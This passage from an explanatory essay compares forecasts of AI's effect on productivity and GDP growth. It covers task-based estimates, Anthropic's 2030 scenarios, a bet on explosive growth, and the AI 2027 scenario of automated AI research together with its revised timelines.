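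Acemoglu's low forecast reflects his view that current models still fail where human judgment matters most. He told Lichtenberg that they can't judge the mood of a room or connect ideas across fields, and that huge gains from automation would need "something close to AGI". So he accepts that the gains depend on how capable AI becomes, and his forecast is low partly because he expects that AGI isn't near.

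Other economists have kept the method but changed the inputs:

- The Penn Wharton Budget Model puts exposure at 40% of labour income, according to Cunningham. That is twice Acemoglu's exposure figure, and the result, 0.15 points a year, is about twice his too.
- Three economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, added adoption rates and links between industries. Filippucci, Gal and Schief, in *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), estimated 0.25–0.6 points of TFP growth a year. A revised abstract, quoted by the blogger himaginary (2025), in *奇跡か伝説か?*, raises this to 0.3–0.9.
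- Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*, give 0.3–0.7 points for the United States and up to 50% less for other G7 economies.

These figures are for TFP. Labour productivity rises by more, because firms invest in extra equipment when TFP improves. Economists often convert a TFP gain into a labour productivity gain by dividing it by labour's share of income, so Acemoglu's original 0.07 points a year becomes 0.12. Haskel and Corrado use 0.12 as the low end of the range of labour productivity forecasts, which runs up to 3.5 points a year. They call the common method "task accounting" and prefer to treat AI as an innovation, estimating its effect from past investment in software, data and research. According to an announcement of a talk by Haskel, from the research institute MS2Discovery, their estimate is up to 1 point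 a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe. Their method is a useful check because it doesn't need an exposure score, and its US result is well above Acemoglu's.

In November 2025, Anthropic used 100,000 real conversations with its model Claude instead of the small trials. Claude estimated how long the tasks in them would have taken with and without AI, which gave an estimated average time saving of about 80%. Trials had typically found smaller savings, and in some cases losses. Assuming that the whole economy would adopt existing AI models within ten years, Anthropic calculated a gain of 1.8 percentage points a year in labour productivity and 1.1 in TFP.

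This estimate was probably too high. It left out the time people spent checking and correcting Claude's work after the conversation. Anthropic also tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with known durations. They had a correlation of 0.44 with the real times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. Anthropic later cut its forecast by about half to account for tasks that Claude failed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Through Anthropic's developer interface, Claude succeeded at about 60% of tasks that would take a person under an hour, and 45% of those over five hours. Halving the TFP figure gives about 0.5 points a year, inside the OECD range. But these success rates also describe older models.

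The most recent version of the calculation, by Korinek and colleagues, comes from Anthropic's research institute. It presents three scenarios for 2030 without assigning them probabilities. The yearly figures come from the MIT Stone Center.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people or firms use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
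| Fall in cost when they do | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| TFP gain by 2030 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.12 points | 0.51 points | 2.10 points |
| GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's forecast, and the substantial one has a yearly TFP gain close to Aghion and Bunel's. GDP rises by much more than TFP because firms add computing power and other capital to do the work they automate. In the extreme scenario, GDP growth reaches 15% a year by 2030. A very large one-time rise in output can produce double-digit growth for a few years if it arrives quickly, but sustaining such growth takes something more, such as automated research.

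The evidence so far doesn't show which inputs are right. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on productivity has been small, and that the recent pickup in productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI. An effect as small as the one Acemoglu predicts would be impossible to detect in national statistics. The extra 0.68 percentage points a year that Aghion and Bunel estimate would be nearly as large as all US TFP growth in 2025, so it should become visible if it lasts for several years.

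## The case for double-digit growth, and the assumptions it needs

Most published forecasts are far below double digits. The November 2025 version of Cunningham's list contains 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. Twelve of them, mainly from academic economists, banks and international organisations, are below 3 percentage points. The two exceptions are 18%, from Korinek and the economist Donghyun Suh, and 30%, from GATE, a model of the world economy that Epoch AI published in 2025. The list presents both as additions to normal growth, but they are total growth rates in the original models.

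AI insiders more often give their figures in interviews and essays. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AI could push growth to something like 10–15% a year. They also quote the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who suggests in his essay "Situational Awareness" that the decade ahead could bring growth of 30% a year or more.

The two high entries in Cunningham's list depend on strong assumptions. Korinek and Suh get 18% by assuming that AI will be able to do all human work within 20 years, and in that scenario wages fall by about 85%. GATE calculates what an ideal planner would do to make people as well off as possible over their lifetimes. That planner would have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, not far below the yearly output of the United States. Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, has said he doesn't predict that US growth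 will average 30% over the next ten years. He expects growth like that to take longer, and he thinks the model could be wrong.

Erdil also reviewed the arguments about explosive growth with Tamay Besiroglu in 2023. Their review set the threshold for such growth at about 30% a year, as did an earlier report by Tom Davidson for the funder Open Philanthropy. FAI's *the limits to explosive growth* describes both works as useful thought experiments but limited in their methods.

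### What happens when machines replace workers

Moll and Imas doubt that growth will reach double digits, but they agree that standard theory allows it. The argument starts with the reason why growth is normally slow. If a bakery has three bakers, a second oven may help them a great deal, but a tenth is almost useless because nobody is free to run it. A common textbook formula gives a whole economy the same property:

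*Y* = *A* × *K*^0.4 × *L*^0.6

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital (machines, buildings and software), *L* is labour and *A* is the level of technology. If capital doubles while the number of workers stays the same, output rises by only 32%. An economy can't grow quickly for long just by adding machines, because each new one adds less output than the last and all of them wear out.

Now suppose that machines can do everything the workers did. A new machine no longer needs a person to go with it, so doubling the machines doubles output:

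*Y* = *A* × *K*

In this version, *A* is the yearly output from each dollar of capital. If the country invests a share *s* of its output in new capital, and a share δ of its existing capital wears out each year, then capital grows by *sAK* − δ*K*. Dividing by *K* gives the growth rate of both capital and output:

growth = *s* × *A* − δ

The result depends heavily on how productive the machines are:

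| Yearly output per dollar of capital (*A*) | Share of output invested (*s*) | Share of capital that wears out (δ) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.33 | 25% | 5% | 3.3% |
| $0.60 | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| $1.00 | 25% | 5% | 20% |
| $0.33 | 45% | 5% | 10% |
| $1.00 | 25% | 20% | 5% |

For example, a robot that costs $100,000 and produces $33,000 of output a year has an *A* of about one third. If its price fell to $33,000, its *A* would be 1. The last row matters because computer chips go out of date much faster than buildings, so an economy that ran mostly on chips would have to spend more of its investment on replacements.

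The present value of *A* is close to one third. Korinek and colleagues assume that US capital is worth about 3.5 years of output, which makes *A* about 0.29. At that value the formula gives growth of 2.1%, almost exactly the normal rate. A country could therefore automate all its work and grow no faster than before if its machines were no more productive per dollar than capital is now. Double-digit growth also requires the machines that replace workers to be cheap.

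### Automated research

Research can make the machines cheaper and better. In this economy, a steady rise in *A* raises output directly and leaves more to invest, so capital also grows faster. If *A* started at one third and rose by 1% a year, the rate at which US TFP grew between 2019 and 2025, growth would start at 4.3% and reach 5.7% after 15 years. If AI sped up research so much that *A* rose by 5% a year, growth would start at 8.3% and reach 17% over the same period.

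AI could also create a feedback loop in which economic growth pays for more research and the resulting technology makes the economy grow faster. When people do the research, the supply of researchers limits the loop, but the number of AI researchers would grow with the number of computers they run on. In some economic models, this kind of growth accelerates without limit. Korinek and colleagues describe work by Philip Trammell and Korinek as a comprehensive framework for growth under transformative AI.

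Even assuming AI could do the vast majority of human tasks, researchers disagree about whether growth would become explosive. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, two researchers debate whether it would, and whether it would stay so for at least a decade. One gives a 65% chance and the other 10–20%, mostly near the low end of what counts as explosive. Both forecasts are conditional on AI having that ability, so the gap between them doesn't reflect disagreement about when it will arrive.

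### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

The September 2026 paper by Korinek and colleagues is the most detailed recent attempt to quantify the argument. Its model divides American workers into two groups. Cognitive workers, who have management, professional, sales or office jobs, make up 62% of employees, and AI can affect only their tasks. Workers in the other group, such as construction workers and electricians, keep working as they do now because the model includes no rapid progress in robotics.

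The researchers choose how often AI does a task alone, as well as its reach, use and cost savings. Workers still earn the income from tasks that AI helps them do, but if AI does a task alone, the income goes to the owners of the computers and firms want more computers. Cognitive workers who lose their jobs look for new ones, often in non-cognitive work, and some stay unemployed for a long time.

The scenarios all start from mid-2026, when AI affected about 14% of tasks and did about 10% of the work on them, or 1.4% of all work.

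| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital compared with no AI | 2.3% higher | 13.8% higher | 56.3% higher |
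| Labour's share of income (60% today) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the modest scenario, AI adds about ten months of growth to the economy over four years. In the substantial scenario, growth is faster than in the best year of the 1990s dot-com boom (4.7% in 1999). Feeding US adults' answers into the model gives a result close to this scenario. In the extreme scenario, the economy would double every four and a half years if growth stayed at its 2030 rate.

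The extreme result comes mostly from the first part of the argument, in which machines replace workers and firms build more machines. Higher total factor productivity explains less than half of the rise in GDP, and the extra capital more than makes up for the output lost to 12% unemployment.

Automated research contributes almost nothing in the model. Research gets a fixed share of GDP, so when AI makes the economy a third larger, research spending also rises by about a third. By 2030 this extra spending has made the stock of ideas only 0.6% larger than it would otherwise have been. Korinek and colleagues call this effect "likely a lower bound", because their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up. The model can account for AI that improves itself only through its inputs, as a larger cost saving on each task. Anthropic's *What will our economic future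 look like?*, an interactive version of the model, says that the extreme scenario would probably require self-improving AI.

Growth would probably not stay at 15.4%. In the model, the share of work that AI affects follows an S-shaped curve, and the extreme scenario ends on a steep part of it. Once the curve flattened, growth would slow unless something else, such as robots in physical jobs, kept it high.

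According to Anthropic, some of the economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. More than one reviewer argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could accelerate technological progress.

### Jack Clark's $44 trillion

On 17 October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund's annual meeting in Bangkok that the singularity had begun. By this he meant a period in which AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly* (2026) reported that one of Anthropic's internal models forecast US output of $44 trillion by 2030, compared with just over $30 trillion now.

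The $44 trillion figure matches the published extreme scenario. Without AI, the model puts US GDP at about $33.5 trillion in 2030, at 2025 prices. *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, raises this by 32.4% to get $44.4 trillion, though it mistakes the 15.4% growth rate for the total extra GDP. GDP reaches $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario and $36.3 trillion in the substantial one. None of these scenarios is a prediction, so "forecast" is too strong a word for the $44 trillion.

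Clark said the number "sounds very outlandish" but follows from the technology continuing to improve. He added that such an expansion would require new industries and inventions. That may be true of the real economy, but the model reaches its $44 trillion without them, by assuming that AI makes existing cognitive work much cheaper and that firms invest heavily to do more of it.

In an interview the year before, Clark had expected much slower growth. Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)* summarises his prediction as 3–5% a year, well below the 20–30% of the most optimistic forecasts. His reason was that the physical world resists digital change. The substantial scenario is only slightly above his earlier range.

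### Five assumptions

Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth within the next 10 to 15 years would require all of the following:

- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
- Technology improves explosively because AI automates research.

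A single year of fast growth doesn't require everything on this list. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, growth exceeds 10% with hardly any contribution from research, and the simple formula gives 20% growth with none if capital is productive enough. The list is much more reasonable for a decade or more of double-digit growth.

#### Speed

To match the extreme scenario, AI's share of work would have to rise from 1.4% to 30% in three and a half years, a 21-fold increase. If the share of employees who use AI daily kept growing at the rate Gallup found in the half year to August 2026, it would rise about fourfold in those three and a half years. Each daily user would then have to give AI about five times as much work.

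The best reply is that habits may matter less once AI works alone. An office worker decides many times a day whether to ask a chatbot for help, but a company that gives its invoice processing to AI agents decides once, and the agents could then handle every invoice. Double-digit growth may not require automation in every industry either. In GATE, world output grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks. But someone still has to connect the agents to each company's systems and take responsibility for their mistakes.

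#### Bottlenecks

The assumption about spending is harder to satisfy than it looks, because people tend to spend a smaller share of their money on things that become very cheap. Suppose an economy consists of two equally important tasks, designing houses and building them, and AI takes over the design while people still do the building. The two tasks are poor substitutes, because extra designs can't replace construction work.

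Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 0.5 means that if design becomes 10% cheaper relative to building, people buy only about 5% more of it relative to building. The formula for output is then:

output = 1 / (0.5 / design + 0.5 / building)

With one unit of each task, output is 1. The table shows what happens as AI makes design more plentiful:

| Design | Building | Output | Share of spending that goes to design |
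|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 9% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 | Almost none |
| Unlimited | 2 | 4 | Almost none |

Even unlimited free design only doubles output. After the first tenfold increase, further progress in design hardly matters, because building has become the bottleneck.

In the last row, the former designers have all become builders. If they can build as well as the others, output quadruples. Spread over 15 years, even that is growth of 9.7% a year, just short of double digits. Real designers would need years of training, and some would never become good builders.

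These results depend heavily on the elasticity. Without retraining, free design would raise output by only 26% if the elasticity were 0.25, 16-fold if it were 0.8, and without limit if it were 1 or more. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 but report that estimates range from below 1 to above 1. They add that one of them, Charles Jones, assumes an even lower value in 2026 work with Chris Tonetti. With a value that low, the tasks that people still do limit an economy's output, however good AI becomes at the rest.

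Bottlenecks limit how much output can rise in total, but they don't rule out a short period of very fast growth. Growth reaches 15.4% in Anthropic's extreme scenario with an elasticity of 0.5. In that scenario, pay outside the cognitive occupations is 34% higher than it would be without AI, because those workers do the scarce tasks that cause the bottleneck.

Moll and Imas mention several other possible bottlenecks. Some jobs are too messy to automate fully. Some services are "relational", meaning customers want a person to provide them, as many parents would for childcare. Scarce physical inputs, such as land and metals, can also limit production. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* adds politics, and asks how the world economy could double in a year when it can take a decade to get the permits for a building.

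The usual answer to the labour bottleneck is robots. If machines could both design and build the houses, no human task would be left to slow production down. This is sound in theory, but the forecast then depends on robots as well as today's kind of AI, and robots would not remove the limits set by land and permits. People who prefer human carers would also still want them, however much machines improved.

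GDP may also miss part of the benefit. If AI made good legal advice almost free, people would be better off, but that advice would add little to GDP. A forecast of low GDP growth therefore doesn't rule out large gains in welfare.

#### Buyers and investment

In the extreme scenario, total income from work in 2030 is only 0.5% higher than it would be without AI, while income from capital is 81% higher. Nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Wealthy people usually spend a smaller share of their income than others, so firms might struggle to sell everything they could produce. The model doesn't include the possibility that job losses reduce spending and cause further job losses.

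Investment could make up for the lost consumer spending. In the simple formula, whatever people don't consume becomes new machines, and building those machines creates demand. But a company builds a data centre only if it expects to have customers eventually. Governments could also redistribute the gains. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transfers worth about 9% of GDP would restore cognitive workers' lost income, and the rest of the economy would still be more than 20% ahead. They note that transfers on this scale in response to technological change have no precedent.

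The speed of investment greatly affects growth even if there are plenty of buyers. When the researchers assumed that capital responds weakly to higher returns, GDP in the extreme scenario rose by 21% instead of 32%. When they assumed that firms could get unlimited capital at the normal return, it rose by 43%. Slow investment alone therefore probably wouldn't keep growth in the extreme scenario below double digits.

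#### Cyber incidents

Clark accepts that the risk is real. In his lecture, published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he said that better coding ability has also made AI much better at cyberattacks, and that attackers and defenders are now racing to use it.

But a single attack would have to be enormous to change long-run growth. If the economy were growing at 15% and an attack wiped out 5% of a year's output, growth that year would be about 9%. The next year it could return to 15% or more. Cyber incidents would keep growth in single digits for longer only if the losses kept increasing, or if fear of attacks made companies slower to give AI access to their systems. The second seems more likely, and it is another reason automation could be slow.

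#### Research

Ideas seem to be getting harder to find. Clark himself points out that research productivity has fallen in most countries for half a century while the number of researchers has grown rapidly. Korinek and colleagues base their model on an estimate of this effect. In the model, doubling the stock of ideas takes about seven times as much research effort, and the full gains take decades to arrive. A hundred times as much effort would eventually increase the stock about fivefold.

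Clark replies that AI has changed the situation. He says Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. He also mentions AI's contributions to famous mathematical problems, trials of drugs that AI largely designed, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely.

These are good reasons to expect faster research in some fields. AI could plausibly increase the amount of thinking that goes into research a thousandfold, which no country could do by training more scientists. But the seven-to-one estimate applies to all research inputs together, including many besides thinking. A new drug still has to go through trials in patients, and a new battery has to survive years of charging. Solving a problem in mathematics may not raise GDP until someone finds a use for the solution. More code is also a weak measure of more research,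 since the extra lines may be less valuable than the first ones.

The researchers built Anthropic's model in a way that keeps the research effect small, so the small effect isn't evidence against Clark. The size of the effect outside software and mathematics is still the least certain part of the argument, and sustained double-digit growth probably depends on it.

### A bet on growth through 2033

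Moll has bet money on his view. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out terms that he and four others agreed to on the social network X on 15 and 16 August 2026. The bet is on whether US output per person, after inflation, will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033.

| Side | Participants and stakes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Growth will reach 15% | William MacAskill $10,000, Samuel Albanie $25,000, Tom Cohen $25,000 | $60,000 |
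| Growth will stay below 15% | Benjamin Moll $40,000, Andrew Ho $200,000 | $240,000 |

The terms measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession wouldn't count. If output per person fell by 12% and then rose by 15%, it would be only about 1% above its old peak.

At odds of 4 to 1, the bet is fair if the chance of 15% growth is 20%, so MacAskill's side should think the chance is higher and Moll's side should think it is lower. MacAskill's side may need to be more confident than that, because they would collect the winnings in a much richer economy, where an extra $240,000 would probably matter less to them.

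The bet doesn't settle whether AI will bring double-digit growth. If output per person grew by 12% a year from 2030 to 2033, Moll would win even though his essay calls such growth extremely unlikely. Under Anthropic's extreme scenario, MacAskill's side would narrowly win, because the scenario's 15.4% logarithmic growth rate equals an ordinary yearly increase of 16.6%, or about 16% per person.

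## The superintelligence view: AI that speeds up its own development

On the superintelligence view, automated research matters more than anything else, especially research on AI itself. If AI takes over that research, each system can help build a better one, and AI might go from roughly human level to far beyond it within a year or two. In Anthropic's model of the economy, by contrast, automated research adds almost nothing by 2030.

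Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, set out this argument ten months before its best-known version appeared. He called it "strikingly plausible" that AGI, roughly an AI that could do a remote worker's job, would arrive by 2027. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Situational Awareness* (2024), the abstract of a talk he gave, summarises his reasoning. In the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, models had gone from a preschooler's abilities to those of a smart high-school student. More computing power and better algorithms were each making AI training about three times as effective every year, which together made it about ten times as effective each year, or 10,000 times over four years. Turning chatbots into agents would bring further gains, so he expected another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 by 2027.

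Hundreds of millions of these AI systems could then work on AI research. As *Situational Awareness Summarized* explains, the argument requires AI to automate only the job of AI researcher, not every job. The 2027 date depends on measurable trends in computing power and algorithms, but also on a loose comparison between AI and schoolchildren.

### The chain of events in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story month by month. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose models are named Agent-0 through Agent-5. There are two endings, and the table below follows the one in which the United States and China keep racing.

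AI 2027 measures this speedup with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company improves its algorithms as much in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it.

| Date in the story | What AI can do | Assumed speed |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Help engineers write code | Multiplier of 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Design and run experiments almost as well as top experts | 3 |
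| March 2027 | Do all the coding in AI research better than the best engineers | 4 |
| June 2027 | Do most AI research, with some human guidance | 10 |
| August to September 2027 | Do all AI research better than any human | 25, then 50 |
| November 2027 | Do AI research vastly better than any human | Not stated |
| December 2027 | Do all cognitive work much better than any human | Not stated |
| Late 2028 | Run factories that build a million robots a month | The robot economy doubles in under a year |

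*AI 2027* considers its story much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, because the early part mostly extends existing trends. It says the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, says the team wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story can be. The timing roughly matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. By publication, 2027 was still their single most likely year for AGI, but their median forecasts were later.

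### When progress speeds itself up

Automating AI research doesn't guarantee that progress will accelerate. Each improvement makes AI a better researcher, but it also uses up one of the easier discoveries, so the next improvement usually takes more work. Progress accelerates only if research output rises by a larger factor than the cost of the next improvement:

time for the next improvement = time for the last one × (rise in cost ÷ rise in output)

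Suppose the first improvement takes a year:

| Output after each improvement | Cost of the next one | Months for each of the first five improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as high | 1.5 times as high | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1, 3.8 |
| 2 times as high | 2 times as high | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.5 times as high | 2 times as high | 12, 16, 21, 28, 38 |

In the top row, progress explodes. In the bottom row, AI keeps getting better, but progress slows because each improvement takes longer than the last, even if AI does all the research.

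The story's dates roughly match the top row. If each multiplier stays constant until the story gives a new one, OpenBrain makes about 32 months of ordinary progress in the five months from March to August 2027, and about 125 months of progress in the three months from August to November. The later step needs about four times as much research, but OpenBrain works more than six times as fast, so it finishes sooner. These figures come from the authors' guesses about how long human researchers would need, not from measurements.

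An intelligence explosion would also have to stop at some point. "AI 2027" gives the example of a multiplier of 100. If the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 normally halves every year, it would then halve every 3.65 days. But if better algorithms can only halve the cost five to ten more times, research would reach that limit in 18 to 37 days. Speeding up research doesn't raise the limit, so the superintelligence view also has to assume that the limit is far above human ability.

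The other main limit is computing power. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and even a company with a million AI researchers has a limited number of chips. "AI 2027" allows for this. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. In June it uses 25% of its computing power for experiments and 6% to run its AI workforce. The multiplier also leaves out growth in computing power, which accounts for about half of normal AI progress and doesn't speed up in the story, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times as fast.

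A shortage of experiments could stop the explosion. In the top row of the example, output doubles with each improvement. If a lack of chips limited that increase to 1.4-fold while the work needed for each improvement still rose 1.5-fold, each improvement would take slightly longer than the last.

*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, presents a simpler model with deliberately cautious assumptions. Its median date for AI to do over 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. In most of its simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035. This suggests that the dates in "AI 2027" depend more on the choice of assumptions than does its prediction that AI will speed up its own development. The model isn't an independent check, though, because METR based it on one by the team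 behind "AI 2027".

### Robots, factories and GDP

The normal technology view predicts slow effects because millions of firms have to change how they work. In "AI 2027", almost none of them have to do so before AI surpasses humans, because OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself and is the only firm that has to reorganise around them. Adoption can still be slow elsewhere in the scenario. In its version of 2026, the US Department of Defense integrates AI slowly because of its bureaucracy and purchasing rules.

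In *AI 2027*, the wider economy changes in 2028, when the American and Chinese governments set up special economic zones and waive most regulations there. In the race ending, AI plans the factories and directs human workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. *AI 2027* compares this to the conversion of car factories to aircraft production in the Second World War.

They base their growth rate partly on the fact that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. They suggest that a fully robotic economy might copy itself just as quickly if it had enough raw materials. The human economy takes about 20 years to double. In the story, growth speeds up roughly 30-fold, which would cut the doubling time to about eight months.

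The car factory is weak evidence for this. It assembles parts that other factories made, and a car is much simpler to make than a car factory. A robot economy would also have to copy its mines, power stations and chip plants. The special zones depend on politics. Governments can remove many of the legal obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise, but the story relies on an arms race to explain why they would. Even then, new medicines get through the US drug regulator at an "excruciatingly slow" pace.

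GDP would give little warning of these events. In the story, GDP starts to rise rapidly only at the end of 2027, around the time AI surpasses humans at all cognitive work. Until then, the most important changes happen inside one company, and its faster research adds little to GDP until it sells the results. GDP figures also come out late. The US government would publish its first estimate for July to September 2027 in late October, about two months after AI had surpassed every human AI researcher.

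Some people who expect superintelligence think GDP data might never show that it is coming. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, expects fairly ordinary growth until a sudden break. His growth forecast for the next few years could therefore closely resemble that of an economist who thinks AI is overhyped.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) plots world GDP per person up to 2050 based on five studies, including one that predicts an intelligence explosion and one that predicts human extinction. It uses a single average growth rate for each study, so even an abrupt change appears as a smooth curve.

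Ordinary growth doesn't count against the superintelligence view, so the view has to be testable in some other way. Sarma and colleagues consider AI's effect on the speed of AI research the most relevant early indicator of rapid capability gains. They suggest that governments should revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. AI companies are in the best position to measure this, but each has reasons not to publish the results unless its competitors do too.

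### Where the two groups of authors agree

In July 2025 a few people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they didn't find any. Nicholas Carlini, who had attended the workshop, then drafted a joint essay with Kokotajlo, Lifland, their co-author Thomas Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper, and that learns and works independently at least as well as top humans. They agreed on several points:

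- Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology. If it automates part of AI research, another part will become the bottleneck, and progress will speed up only moderately.
- If companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the effects won't be normal at all.
- AI could beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and yet still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.
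- A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

Their main disagreement is about whether a company can build strong AGI in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think it can't, because AI has to learn from real-world use, which limits how fast it can improve. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind "AI 2027", predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and then become capable enough to overcome such obstacles.

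Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is unusually weak for AI research, because a failed experiment on a computer doesn't kill anyone and the researcher often gets the result within hours or days. It is much stronger once an AI that is superb at AI research has to run a hospital or a steelworks. "AI 2027" assumes that Agent-5 can quickly teach itself to outperform top experts in other fields from easily available materials. If much of what it needs to know isn't written down, AI research could speed up enormously while most of the economy changed slowly.

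Parts of the joint essay already look outdated. It predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but by October 2026 Clark could point to AI's contributions to famous mathematical problems. The essay also said that strong AGI probably wouldn't arrive before 2029, and the "AI 2027" team has since moved its forecasts much earlier.

### How the forecasts changed

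"AI 2027" first moved its forecast dates later and then moved them earlier. The table shows its median forecasts, except in the last row. The rows are not all comparable because the milestones differ.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
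| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is so good that the company would choose an all-AI staff over a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

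At first, AI progressed at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had slipped to December 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

The April update, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), reversed the trend, mainly because Kokotajlo now thought METR's "time horizon" was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. Time horizon is the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In August, AI Futures Project estimated that the world was moving at 70–90% of the story's pace. One of the story's predictions, that China would bring its AI companies together in a single national effort by mid-2026,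 was clearly wrong.

The August update also used a simple new method based on "coding uplift", which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2, a gain of 100% over their normal speed. He thought this gain was doubling every five months and that an automated coder would need an uplift of about 20, a gain of 1,900%. Going from 100% to 1,900% takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028.

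The forecast depends on uncertain estimates of uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up work. In a METR study, the uplift was only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 would delay the forecast arrival of the automated coder by a year. In surveys of Anthropic employees, the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the two figures are different kinds of average, one of them a median among 30 heavy users, so they don't give a reliable growth rate.

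### Evidence on AI research in late 2026

The largest revision came in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold, which put it five months ahead of "AI 2027". Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

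This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research as a whole, not just the coding. But METR wouldn't have been surprised by any overall speedup between 1.3-fold and 3-fold. If AI caused 80% of it, AI's contribution could be anywhere from about 1.2-fold to 2.4-fold. In August the authors had considered AI's effect on research speed to be well behind the story. Much of the change therefore reflects a new estimate of something outsiders can barely observe. They published the update quickly and warned that it might contain modelling errors.

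A speedup of 1.7 also fits the normal technology view, because Narayanan and Kapoor had agreed that partial automation would make research moderately faster. Bottlenecks also seem to matter a lot, since METR thinks Anthropic's progress is only about twice as fast, even though Clark reported an almost tenfold rise in code.

Evidence that AI can choose which experiments to run would weaken the normal technology view more, because "AI 2027" treats this "research taste" as the hardest part of research to automate. In early results from P-Zero Research, cited in the August update, Anthropic's model Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers, but much of the most valuable research has answers that are harder to check.

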